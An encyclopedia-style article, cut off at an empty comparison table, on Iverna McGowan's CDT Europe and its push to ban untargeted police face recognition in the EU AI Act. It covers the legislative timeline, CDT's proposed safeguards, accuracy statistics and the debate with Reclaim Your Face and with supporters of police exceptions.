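# Iverna McGowan, CDT Europe and the call to ban biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

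## Iverna McGowan, CDT Europe and the 2021 proposal on face recognition

Iverna McGowan is an Irish human rights advocate who from 2020 to 2024 directed CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation based in Washington. In those years the European Union negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act, and the rules on police use of face recognition in public places were among the most disputed parts of the law. Under McGowan, CDT Europe asked lawmakers to ban the scanning of crowds and to remove the exceptions for law enforcement.

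Most of McGowan's earlier career was in human rights. The fullest account is the OECD's speaker biography, *Iverna McGowan*, which lists a law degree from Maastricht, work at the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, a team leader role at the French IT company Groupe Open, and seven years at Amnesty International's EU lobbying office as advocacy director for Europe and executive director. Amnesty International (2018) announced McGowan's departure in September 2018. McGowan then joined the European regional office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights as a senior adviser and led its work on online civic space, people's freedom to speak and organise on the internet. After CDT Europe, McGowan returned to the UN human rights office as an adviser on technology.

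McGowan took over an existing CDT office in Brussels. CPDP's *Iverna McGowan*, from the website of a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, says McGowan "founded and then Directed" the Centre for Democracy & Technology from 2020 to 2024. But CDT dates from 1994, and an undated speaker biography, the Charles Koch Institute's *Jens-Henrik Jeppesen*, describes Jeppesen, a former government affairs manager at Intel and Dell, as running a CDT office and team in Brussels. CDT's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) calls McGowan the "new director" of its European office and says CDT "appointed" McGowan to the post. The word "founded" may refer to a later reorganisation, since the OECD biography also gives McGowan the title Secretary General, but neither the CPDP nor the OECD biography names a new body or a founding date.

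CDT works on free expression online, encryption, government surveillance and discrimination by algorithms. It deals with both campaigners and technology companies. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft were among the top sponsors of its 2020 annual gala. The Brussels office does the same kind of work, aimed at the EU institutions and member states, and shares policy positions with the Washington office.

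CDT Europe's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023) set out CDT's general view on face recognition. CDT wanted a ban on untargeted scanning by police, in which software checks every face in a crowd against a database. For targeted scanning, in which officers run one selected person's image against a database, it wanted a moratorium until robust safeguards and effective limits exist. CDT Europe referred readers to a paper by Jake Laperruque that CDT had published in the United States in August 2022. CDT's American side cited the same paper in *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024), which urged the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to adopt rules on how they buy, deploy and account for the technology. Unlike a permanent ban on all police use, a conditional moratorium leaves room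 to negotiate safeguards of this kind.

### How a face recognition system works

A face recognition system starts from an image, such as a passport photo, a frame from a street camera or a picture on an officer's phone. The software finds the face in the image and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. It then compares this template with one or more stored templates and scores how similar each pair is. Two photographs of the same person never produce identical templates, so the operator has to choose a threshold score above which the system reports a match.

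A high threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the people the police are looking for, and a low one does the reverse. Even a small error rate matters in a crowd. If 20,000 people walk past a camera and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce about 20 false matches. If two of the passers-by are on a watchlist and the system finds both, about 20 of its 22 alerts will still point to the wrong person.

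Modern face recognition systems have an error rate of about one in a thousand under good conditions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Good conditions mean a cooperative person and a clear picture, as when someone unlocks a phone. On surveillance images, accuracy is much lower and harder to measure. The US National Academies reported in briefing slides that widely used American systems produce false matches more often for Black people and some other groups, though the rates are low in absolute terms.

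Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with one stored template to check that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with a database to find out who the person is. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, explained the practical consequences in *Remote biometric identification* (2023). In verification, the template can stay on the phone or in the passport chip, and the person knowingly presents themselves. Identification needs a database that usually belongs to somebody else, and the chance of a mistaken match rises as that database grows.

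### Remote, real-time and post identification

The AI Act debate centred on a narrower category, remote biometric identification (RBI). RBI systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a reference database. Faces are the main case. In a later guide to the Act, CDT Europe (2024) also listed gait, posture, voice, eye movement, heart rate, odour and typing patterns among the traits included in its definition of biometric identification.

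Whether a system is remote depends on whom it scans, not on a fixed distance. In EDRi's airport examples, a kiosk is not remote if it scans only a traveller who has enrolled in advance and steps up to it. Ceiling cameras that flag anyone who has not enrolled are remote, because they scan everybody in the hall. EDRi concluded that RBI is better described as many-to-many matching, because the software has to process every face in view even when the police are searching for one person.

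Two further terms decide which rules apply:

- **Real-time and post RBI.** In real-time RBI, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. Post RBI works on material that somebody recorded earlier, such as yesterday's camera footage. The software may be identical in both.
- **Publicly accessible space.** This is a physical place, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they must pay. Streets, parks, shopping centres and stadiums count. Websites do not.

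### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each settle their own amendments, and neither can adopt the law without the other. They usually resolve their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state. The main dates were:

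- **21 April 2021:** the Commission publishes its proposal.
- **6 December 2022:** the Council agrees its negotiating position.
- **14 June 2023:** the Parliament adopts its own.
- **December 2023:** negotiators reach a political agreement.
- **March and May 2024:** the Parliament and then the Council approve the final text.
- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.

The Commission considered a moratorium on face recognition before it proposed the AI Act. A leaked draft of its 2020 White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the Act, included the moratorium, but the published version did not (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021).

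The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The Commission wanted to prohibit, wholly or in part, practices that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies could sell high-risk systems, and authorities could use them, if they met a set of duties. Limited-risk systems were subject to transparency duties, and the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for all other systems.

Real-time RBI was in the top tier, but only when police used it in publicly accessible spaces, and the ban was conditional. A member state could pass a law to allow it for three purposes:

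1. a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
3. the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of a suspect or perpetrator of a crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and allows for a European Arrest Warrant.

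The police would need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority for each "individual use". In urgent cases they could begin first and ask shortly afterwards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found this safeguard hard to interpret. An individual use might mean one operation at one railway station, or one purpose with no obvious end, such as a search for everybody on a list of missing children. The Commission had not explicitly required governments to publish how many authorisations they issued, so outsiders would struggle to find out which interpretation was being used. The two scholars also pointed out that any authorised use requires a network of cameras and software, which the police can later use for other purposes.

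The ban did not cover post RBI, so police could still analyse footage of a demonstration after it had ended. Post RBI fell in the high-risk tier, where the developer would have to manage risks, meet standards for training data and keep logs of when the system ran and which database it used, and two people would have to check a match before anyone relied on it. CDT Europe noted in 2023 that the ban also did not cover real-time face recognition in private places, such as homes and offices. The ban did not cover live video streams on the internet either.

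The ban also did not cover supermarkets, stadium owners or city councils, since it applied only to law enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, narrowed this gap. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explained that it typically covers such users, who would need valid consent from each person who walks past unless a member state has passed a proportionate law permitting the scanning. Such consent is practically impossible to obtain. EDRi accepted that the GDPR contains a strong prohibition but was less reassured by it, because companies and public bodies kept relying on its exceptions while data protection authorities pursued them.

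The ban also covered use but not sale, so a European company could still export a system that police in the EU could not lawfully use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave the example of the French firm Idemia, which had sold face recognition to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau when it was called Morpho.

### CDT Europe's first responses

In June 2020, a year before the proposal, CDT answered the consultation on the White Paper. *Center for Democracy & Technology's Response to the European Commission Consultation* (2020) argued that existing law already ruled out most RBI in public spaces. Under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may interfere with privacy only where this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. CDT saw no way for RBI to pass that test, because a camera that looks for one person checks the identity of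 everyone in range. It also rejected consent as a justification, since a person does not agree to a biometric check by walking down a street. CDT asked the Commission for guidance that RBI in public is incompatible with European law. It did not ask for a new prohibition, presumably because it thought existing law already prohibited most such uses.

The Commission's proposal made that approach difficult to sustain, because a law that lists the purposes for which police may use real-time RBI implies that some uses are lawful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, reacted within two days. In *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, Pingen (2021) reported that the Supervisor welcomed the draft but regretted that the Commission had not taken up earlier calls for a moratorium on RBI in publicly accessible spaces.

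CDT Europe took up the Supervisor's concern in May 2021, when it responded to a Council of Europe consultation on a possible AI treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more member countries. CDT Europe (2021) wrote that police use of face recognition "can pose a particularly high threat to human rights" because of racial profiling and indiscriminate surveillance. It argued that the systems had proved less accurate for women and people with dark skin, and that a mistaken identification in a criminal case can lead to someone losing their liberty. It also cited Russia, where the authorities were using face recognition to find and arrest people who had attended protests, including peaceful ones. Where the risk to rights was high, CDT Europe thought it desirable "to consider a moratorium" until robust safeguards and effective limitations were in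 place.

That is milder than both the 2020 text and the ban on untargeted scanning that the office demanded in 2023. But the 2021 answer covered all police face recognition, including the search for a single suspect's photo in a database, which is a broader subject than the RBI in public spaces that CDT wrote about in 2020. CDT Europe had not yet made the distinction between untargeted and targeted scanning that later allowed it to ask for a ban on the first and a moratorium on the second.

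Few statements on the proposal in McGowan's own words are available from 2021, and CDT Europe's papers give the institution's position. One sign of McGowan's personal involvement is in *Position Statement on the EU AI Act*, published that July by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in which Wisniak (2021) thanked McGowan and five others for their feedback. The statement went further than CDT Europe had in May, calling for a general prohibition on automated recognition of human features in public, in any context. McGowan's feedback does not prove agreement with the whole statement.

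CDT Europe also made a submission on the AI Act itself. In a later summary of its first reaction, the office said it had welcomed the Commission's step to protect society from the risks of AI but objected that the draft lacked a rights-based approach. It also objected to the broad exceptions for law enforcement, which in its view left room for untargeted scanning of crowds.

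## CDT Europe's case for banning untargeted scanning

CDT Europe made its most detailed case in the February 2023 briefing paper, which names no individual author. Two months earlier, the Council had agreed a negotiating position that lengthened the list of law-enforcement exceptions. The Parliament was still working on its position, so CDT Europe addressed its recommendations mainly to members of the Parliament (MEPs), who could still vote to delete the exceptions.

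### Real-time and post identification

The Commission's proposal barred police from identifying people in public in real time, with exceptions, but let them do so afterwards. CDT Europe called this distinction "arbitrary". Police could film a demonstration, store the faces and compare them with a database the next day. They would learn who had attended, just as they would from live scanning, without needing evidence that anyone in the crowd had broken the law. Euronews (2023) mentioned in April that Austrian police had reportedly used face recognition against protesters.

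The distinction between live and later identification has some basis. An alert from a live camera gives officers very little time to decide whether to stop someone, while later analysis leaves time for a second check and an application to a judge. But police can search a recording for as long as they keep it, including for purposes nobody had in mind when it was made. These differences might justify different safeguards, but they do not explain why identifying a whole crowd should be unlawful live and lawful from a recording the next day.

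CDT Europe was also unconvinced by the distinction between public and private places, which it found ambiguous and unable to show when police violate someone's rights. It wanted the law to account for the risk each use creates in its context.

### Untargeted and targeted scanning

CDT Europe instead proposed a distinction based on whom the software checks. Untargeted scanning checks every face in view, either live or in recorded footage, for example when police try to identify everyone who passed a security camera the previous day. CDT Europe's examples were recording the identity of everyone at a protest, cataloguing who attends a service at a mosque, and looking for undocumented migrants outside hospitals and schools.

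Targeted scanning starts with a person an officer has already picked out. Police might legitimately use it to identify a suspect when there are strong reasons to think the person committed a crime. CDT Europe argued that targeted scanning cannot happen in real time in the strict sense, because a human first has to choose the person and submit the image. An officer who photographs someone in the street can still get an answer almost at once, and CDT Europe called this "near real-time" use. Police could also abuse targeted scanning, for instance to identify the leader of a protest.

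The word "targeted" is easy to misread. The Commission's first exception allowed a "targeted search" for specific victims of crime, and a watchlist might contain only one face. In CDT Europe's terms, a live search for that person is still untargeted, because the cameras have to check every passer-by. Euronews (2023) published the same argument about suspects in November, saying that police cannot look for them this way "without scanning the features of everyone in a public space". In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* mistakenly reported that CDT Europe wanted to block "targeted scanning of crowds", rather than untargeted scanning.

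Police could use repeated targeted searches to identify a crowd. An officer could crop 200 faces from a photograph of a demonstration and run them one at a time, and each search would fit the definition of targeted scanning. CDT Europe relied on prior court authorisation to prevent this, describing it as a critical protection against untargeted use and against police stockpiling the identities of people at protests, places of worship and hospitals. The distinction between targeted and untargeted scanning therefore works only if a judge can see how many searches the police are making and why.

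CDT Europe wanted the Act itself to state the distinction. The Commission's draft did not make clear whether the ban covered both kinds of scanning. The Council's version came closer. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles) described RBI systems as typically scanning several people at once. CDT Europe asked lawmakers to define "remote" so that the ban would clearly cover generalised scanning.

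### A ban without police exceptions

CDT Europe classed untargeted scanning by police as an unacceptable risk and asked for an outright ban. It argued that the Commission's ban had so many exceptions that they "effectively swallow the rule". It also objected that the draft did not define the urgent cases in which police could start scanning without prior approval.

The weakness of this argument is that it describes what scanning does to the people in the crowd but does not work through a case in which a live search might find a kidnapped child or stop an attack. Anyone who supports a ban without exceptions has to accept that police will sometimes go without a tool that might have helped. CDT Europe could have answered that cameras installed for rare emergencies can also be used for everything else, a point legal scholars had already made about the proposal, but its paper does not develop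 it.

The paper's recommendations are also narrower than its argument. The body of the text defines untargeted scanning to include post RBI and says that the Act should prohibit it. The closing recommendations, however, ask MEPs to push for "a ban on untargeted uses of real-time remote biometric identification" and to delete the exceptions to the real-time ban. None of them would extend the ban to recordings. A new definition of "remote" would not do so either, since the words "real-time" would remain in the article. If MEPs followed the recommendations exactly, police could still identify people in a crowd from recorded footage under the rules for high-risk systems, which is the loophole that the paper opens by criticising.

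The paper supports a ban on untargeted post RBI in principle but does not ask for the amendment that would have created one. The most likely explanation is tactical, since amendments to delete the real-time exceptions were already before the Parliament and the recommendations mention the opportunity to support them. The omission may also have been careless drafting.

### Conditions for targeted scanning

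For targeted scanning, CDT Europe proposed four main safeguards:

1. A court authorises the scan before police run it.
2. The judge checks that police have good reasons to believe the person has committed a serious crime listed in the Act.
3. Police never arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone.
4. The authorities tell suspects that police used the technology, and give the defence the details.

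The second condition is based on the presumption of innocence, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. CDT Europe objected that neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's required police to show a link between the person they wanted to identify and a crime. Under the fourth condition, the defence would learn which algorithm and settings the police used, which photograph they submitted and whether anyone had altered it. It would also learn which other people the system had returned as possible matches and whether the police had investigated them. This would matter a great deal to a defendant who was one of several possible matches.

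The office did not think the duties for high-risk systems could replace these safeguards. Most of those duties fell on developers, and very few on the police forces that would use the systems. Biometric systems would need an outside assessment before sale, but the assessors would apply technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose meetings are hard for public interest groups to get into.

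The conditions as written create two practical problems. An officer who photographs someone in the street cannot obtain a court order on the spot, so requiring prior authorisation would end most near real-time use unless the law added an urgent procedure. CDT Europe did not propose one. And if police may scan only people they suspect of a serious crime, they may not use the software to identify an unconscious victim or a lost child. CDT Europe may not have intended to rule this out, since it was concerned with suspects and protesters.

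### Migrants and borders

CDT Europe wanted the same protection for people on the move. In December 2022 it had joined other organisations in an appeal to EU leaders. Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* (2022), an open letter from that month, argued that the original proposal did not adequately prevent the harms of AI in migration, where the technology becomes part of wider systems of over-surveillance and criminalisation. CDT Europe's *International Human Rights Day*, an article from the same week, objected to a carve-out for the EU's large migration databases, including Eurodac and the Schengen Information System. It also explained that, under the office's rights-based approach, lawmakers should treat a system as riskier when it is more likely to infringe people's rights or when the infringement would be more serious. On that test, the same software may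 pose a greater risk at a border than elsewhere, because people arriving there are often fleeing conflict or persecution and may face detention.

By February 2023 CDT Europe had two more objections, both to the Council's text. The Council had excluded border control areas from the definition of publicly accessible spaces, so the real-time ban would not apply there. It had also exempted police and migration authorities from registering their high-risk systems in a public EU database. CDT Europe asked MEPs to reject every such exemption. It also argued that undocumented migrants already avoid hospitals for fear of the authorities, and that databases linked to face recognition could make it easier to deny them treatment, though it cited no case in which this had happened.

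### The demands in June and September 2023

In June 2023, as the trilogues approached, Ceraulo and Reis (2023) restated the office's position more simply in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*. They urged the Council to accept a ban on untargeted face recognition by police and migration authorities, and a moratorium on targeted use by police until robust safeguards and effective limitations were in place. They also wanted negotiators to reject the exemption from registration, and the Council to give people a way to complain to a national authority.

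As worded, the bulletin extended the proposed ban to post RBI, which is used on recordings, because it called for a ban on untargeted use without specifying "real-time". By then, the Parliament had voted for a full ban on real-time RBI in public and a ban on post RBI with a narrow exception for serious crime. Ceraulo and Reis asked the governments to heed that position.

The bulletin was stricter on targeted scanning than the February recommendations. The February paper mentioned a moratorium as CDT's general view, but it asked MEPs for conditions under which police could use the technology. Under a moratorium, police would have to stop until those conditions existed. The two positions would differ in practice only if the Act did not contain the safeguards from its first day. The moratorium also covered only law enforcement, so it would not have applied to a migration officer who compared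 one arriving person's face with a database. This is surprising given how much the office emphasized borders.

By September, CDT Europe had dropped the word "moratorium". Reis and Ceraulo (2023), in *EU Tech Policy Brief*, called for a prohibition on mass surveillance through "indiscriminate and arbitrary uses of biometric technologies". Other uses would be lawful case by case, under rules that ensured transparency, proportionality, oversight and redress. Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* reported that CDT Europe thought uses at border crossings needed such rules. This position was easier to negotiate from but vaguer, since governments could say that none of their own uses was indiscriminate or arbitrary.

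### McGowan's own statements

McGowan directed the office throughout this period but signed few of its texts on face recognition. The Human Rights Day article names no author, so it counts as the institution's view. The clearest signed statement came in March 2024, after the negotiations. In *A Series on the EU AI Act*, Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan (2024) went through the eight practices that the Act prohibits and doubted that some of these rules amount to prohibitions, because of the breadth of their exceptions. They called the exceptions for real-time identification by police "broad". The office had made the same complaint about the draft a year earlier.

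According to Reis and Ceraulo, McGowan also told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that AI could "turbocharge unlawful surveillance" in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where governments often target journalists and human rights defenders. After moving to the UN human rights office, McGowan said that predictive policing and biometric recognition "can disproportionately affect minorities, reinforcing historical injustices" in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview with the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). McGowan also said that governments must be able to prohibit a technology that lacks sufficient guardrails.

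### The evidence on errors and discrimination

CDT Europe supported the claim about minorities with three pieces of evidence, including a 2021 EU Fundamental Rights Agency study of police stops. According to the February paper, police in some EU countries stopped almost half of the people from certain minorities. The figure does not involve face recognition, and the paper gives no comparable rate for the majority population. The paper uses the figure to support a different claim, that surveillance technology will reproduce existing disparities in policing even if engineers remove the bias from the algorithms. If officers already stop one group more often, that group is likely to make up more of the watchlist.

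The second was a 2019 US government study, which the office cited through the *Washington Post*. According to the study, some algorithms were 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. That figure describes only the worst products tested. The ratio also doesn't show how often errors occur. If an algorithm wrongly matches one white man in a million, a hundredfold difference means it wrongly matches one Asian or Black person in 10,000, which is very unequal but still rare.

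The third was the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, a London street festival of Caribbean culture where the Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition. CDT Europe wrote that the test led to a mistaken arrest and many false positives. It was right about the false positives, as Sky News' *Police facial recognition trial led to 'erroneous arrest'* (2017) counted about 35 false matches and only one accurate one.

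The arrest is more complicated because it followed from the accurate match. TruePublica's *Lifting The Lid On The Met's Notting Hill Facial Recognition Operation*, an observer's account, explains that the software correctly recognised someone listed on the watchlist as wanted for a rioting offence, but police had already arrested that person after compiling the list. A 2018 article from *The Register*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, confirms that the list was out of date. The Met denied the claim of a false arrest, according to Identity Week's *UK police deny false face recognition arrest claim*. The case is therefore better evidence of faulty records than of faulty recognition. It also shows a limit of CDT Europe's third safeguard, since the officers had a match and what looked like a valid warrant.

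False alerts have become much rarer since then, at least in British police data. The UK has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police, but its forces publish figures on live use. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, or about ten false alerts. The force's own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 962 arrests in the same period. A later Met statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gave 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces.

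These percentages are not comparable with the older ones, because critics in 2018 divided false alerts by all alerts. By that measure the Met's error rate was 98 per cent, and South Wales Police had 2,451 false positives among 2,685 matches, or 91 per cent, according to IAPP's *Investigation finds high level of inaccuracy from police use of facial recognition*. The Met now divides by all the faces that pass the camera, which gives a far smaller percentage for any system. Accuracy has still improved. In 2017 the carnival test produced about 35 false matches for each correct one, and in 2025 the Met had roughly one false alert for every 96 arrests.

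An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 faces and the false-match rate is 0.1 per cent:

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 false alerts

At the Met's reported rate, the same crowd would produce 0.15 false alerts, or about one false alert for every seven events of that size. An argument against live scanning based on the number of mistakes would have been strong in 2017, but it is weak against a system with so few false alerts.

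A low false alert rate per face does not guarantee useful alerts. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is almost exactly the Met's error rate per face. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all of them correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and the force called the technology "100 percent" accurate. But a system with the Met's error rate would produce no false alerts in 180,000 faces a little more than half the time, so the sample is too small to support the claim. None of these figures includes people on a watchlist whom the cameras missed.

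The evidence on race is less settled. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, but the Met told BBC News that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends partly on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the software treated everyone alike and half of them were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent were Black, that would happen less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a false match requires a similar face on the list.

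Police forces have also relied on a British equitability study from March 2023, which found no false positives at match thresholds of 0.64 or higher; the Met uses 0.64. Pete Fussey, a professor who had co-written an independent review of the Met's early trials, objected that the study had not assessed false matches at that setting, as Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reported in August 2025. A test with no false matches can show that errors are rare, but not whether the remaining errors fall equally on everyone.

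The dispute returned to Notting Hill the same month, when eleven civil liberties and anti-racist groups asked the Metropolitan Police to drop its plan to use live face recognition at the 2025 carnival, citing racial bias, according to a *Guardian* story in Statewatch's *Facial recognition cameras too racially biased to use at Notting Hill carnival* (2025). The force later confirmed in reply to a freedom of information request that its commanders had approved the technology for the event. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), a Green Party member of the assembly still argued that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities.

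CDT Europe mainly objects to the scanning of people whom the software correctly does not flag, so better accuracy would not resolve its objection. The Met scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) added that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest.

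## The wider ban sought by Reclaim Your Face and the governments' case for exceptions

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European campaign groups, wanted to ban all remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places. Most EU governments wanted broader exceptions for police than the Commission had proposed. CDT Europe's position was much closer to the coalition's, but they disagreed about what police should be allowed to do with a picture of a single suspect.

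### The coalition and its petition

Twelve civil society groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. By January 2021 the coalition had grown to 22 groups, and EUbusiness quoted EDRi, then a network of 44 organisations, speaking for the coalition. The campaign opposed biometric mass surveillance, a term that the AI Act does not define. EDRi uses it for RBI in publicly accessible spaces and for biometric identification that disproportionately affects certain groups, such as migrants.

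The coalition's main public tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must formally consider if a million people sign it. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. The organisers asked for a law that would permanently end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses" of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance. They collected signatures from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022 (Reclaim Your Face, *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative*, 2021). According to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*, the final count was 78,092, less than 8 per cent of the threshold.

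The organisers linked the low number of signatures to their refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media. Only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and all six had used such advertising, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). More than a third of the signatures came from Germany.

The petition had no formal effect, but by then the coalition had 76 member organisations and access to lawmakers. In May 2022 some members met Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the Act, and 53 organisations signed an open letter to the Parliament. Tudorache then promised to table amendments for a more comprehensive ban. Reclaim Your Face saw this as a sign of its influence, but also wrote that Tudorache had listened to colleagues in most of the political groups.

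### The argument against any exception

The coalition asked MEPs to change the Commission's rule on RBI so that the ban applied to every public and private user, covered recordings as well as live video, and had no exceptions. This would stop supermarkets, universities and city councils, as well as police forces, from using RBI in public.

EDRi's draft amendments went further, seeking to keep RBI systems that might be used in public places off the market and to stop police from searching private face databases. Companies such as Clearview AI, which collected photographs of people from the internet, sell such searches. Euronews reported that Italian and Greek regulators had fined Clearview millions of euros, and that Swedish regulators had fined the national police for using its service.

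Opponents of exceptions point out that a live search scans everyone who passes, so people can refuse only by staying away. EDRi called this coercive, because people who need to use a street or a station cannot freely consent to the scan. People who fear identification may avoid a protest, a clinic, a lawyer's office or an LGBTQI+ venue. They do not know whose faces are on the watchlist, so even people the police are not looking for may be careful.

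On this view, the usual safeguards do not prevent the harm. Better accuracy reduces false alerts, a court order protects the person on the watchlist from an unjustified search, and human review can catch a mistake before an arrest, but none of these restores the anonymity of the other people in the street. EDRi did not think warning signs made a difference either. Amnesty International's adviser Mher Hakobyan concluded in *European Parliament adopts ban on facial recognition* (2023) that no technical or other fix could make RBI compatible with human rights law.

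EDRi also objected to narrow exceptions on practical grounds, comparing them to drilling a hole in a bucket. Police do not know in advance which street a missing child or a terrorist will use, so even a narrow purpose can justify a wide network of cameras. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned that police routinely cite such cases to justify near-permanent surveillance, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). EDRi also said the Commission's list of crimes was long enough to allow cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants.

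This argument is strongest against permanent camera networks and weaker against a single camera that police put outside a station for one afternoon. EDRi's guide does not measure how many people change their behaviour. The effect presumably depends on how often they pass the cameras and what they think happens to the data.

### How far CDT Europe agreed

CDT Europe worked alongside the campaign, but there is no evidence that it joined. In its February 2023 paper, CDT Europe referred readers to EDRi's guide and linked to the Reclaim Your Face website when it mentioned its "civil society partners". But the coalition's May 2022 lists of members and campaign partners do not include CDT.

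CDT also signed none of the three main joint texts:

- **November 2021:** EDRi and nine other organisations drafted *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which called for a ban on live and post RBI by all users and the removal of the exceptions. The text mentions 114 signatories, though one published copy lists 120. One of them, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has a similar name to CDT but is a different organisation.
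- **May 2022:** None of the 53 organisations behind the open letter to the Parliament was CDT.
- **September 2023:** The 115 signatories of *EU policymakers* (2023), a statement on police technology, included individual academics as well as organisations. They wanted a full ban on live and post RBI, without exception, including in border areas and around migration detention facilities. They also wanted to stop companies from exporting systems that the EU bans.

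CDT Europe's missing signature does not prove that it disagreed. It had joined the appeal on migration in December 2022, and McGowan had given feedback on the 2021 position statement by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, one of the campaign's partners. But all three joint texts went beyond what CDT Europe was asking for in its own papers at the time.

CDT Europe and Reclaim Your Face differed most clearly over searches for a single suspect. Suppose a street camera records a robbery, and detectives cut the robber's face out of the footage to compare it with a police database. CDT Europe would call this targeted scanning and allow it with a court order and evidence of a serious crime. Reclaim Your Face wanted to ban post RBI outright, and EDRi's draft definition covered any system *capable* of identifying people at a distance. The detectives' software would probably fall under that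 definition because it could process every face in the recording.

The two were closer on the case of an officer who photographs someone in the street and runs the picture through a database. EDRi treated mobile face recognition as non-remote, which put it outside the proposed ban, but warned that police could use it for racial profiling.

CDT Europe's 2023 paper dealt with police and migration authorities, while the coalition wanted the rules to cover shops and local councils too. By September 2023, however, CDT Europe was calling for a ban on "indiscriminate and arbitrary uses" of biometric technologies, wording close to that of the citizens' initiative. The initiative's wording had left some room for targeted uses, which the coalition's later demands on RBI ruled out.

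### The public-safety argument

The case for exceptions is strongest when police have little time. Suppose a kidnapper takes a child through a large railway station. The police have the child's photograph and hundreds of cameras, but not enough officers to watch every screen. Software could find the child within seconds, while searching the recordings the next day might be too late. The same reasoning applies to a known terrorist on the way to a target. For everyone else in the station, the check lasts a moment and officers need never learn their names. A government that gives up the tool accepts a small risk of a terrible loss to spare many people a brief intrusion.

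Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, took this position in a BBC interview in June 2023. She wanted "strict guardrails" that would rule out real-time use except in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

The exception for suspects would apply far more often, because police are always looking for people wanted for serious crimes, some of whom may hurt someone else before officers find them. In 2023, EDRi complained that there was no public evidence that these systems make people safer. The Metropolitan Police's later arrest figures partly answer that complaint by showing that live scanning can find wanted people, but not how many children it has rescued or attacks it has prevented, the cases supporters mention most.

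Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales from 2014 to 2020, called the Parliament's position effectively a blanket ban on face recognition in public places, and argued that a total ban would "protect known criminals" and put innocent people at risk. Jacques (2023), in *EU's landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety*, also quoted Porter as saying that the public clearly supported controlled use against serious crime. By then Porter was chief privacy officer at Corsight, a company that sells face recognition. Porter's description of a blanket ban was also too broad, because the Parliament still allowed police to search recordings with a judge's permission.

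### The Council's position of December 2022

The governments kept the ban on real-time RBI in principle, as heise online's *AI Regulation* reported, but agreed to let police and border guards use the technology in many more cases. CDT Europe objected to each of the main changes:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position | CDT Europe's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
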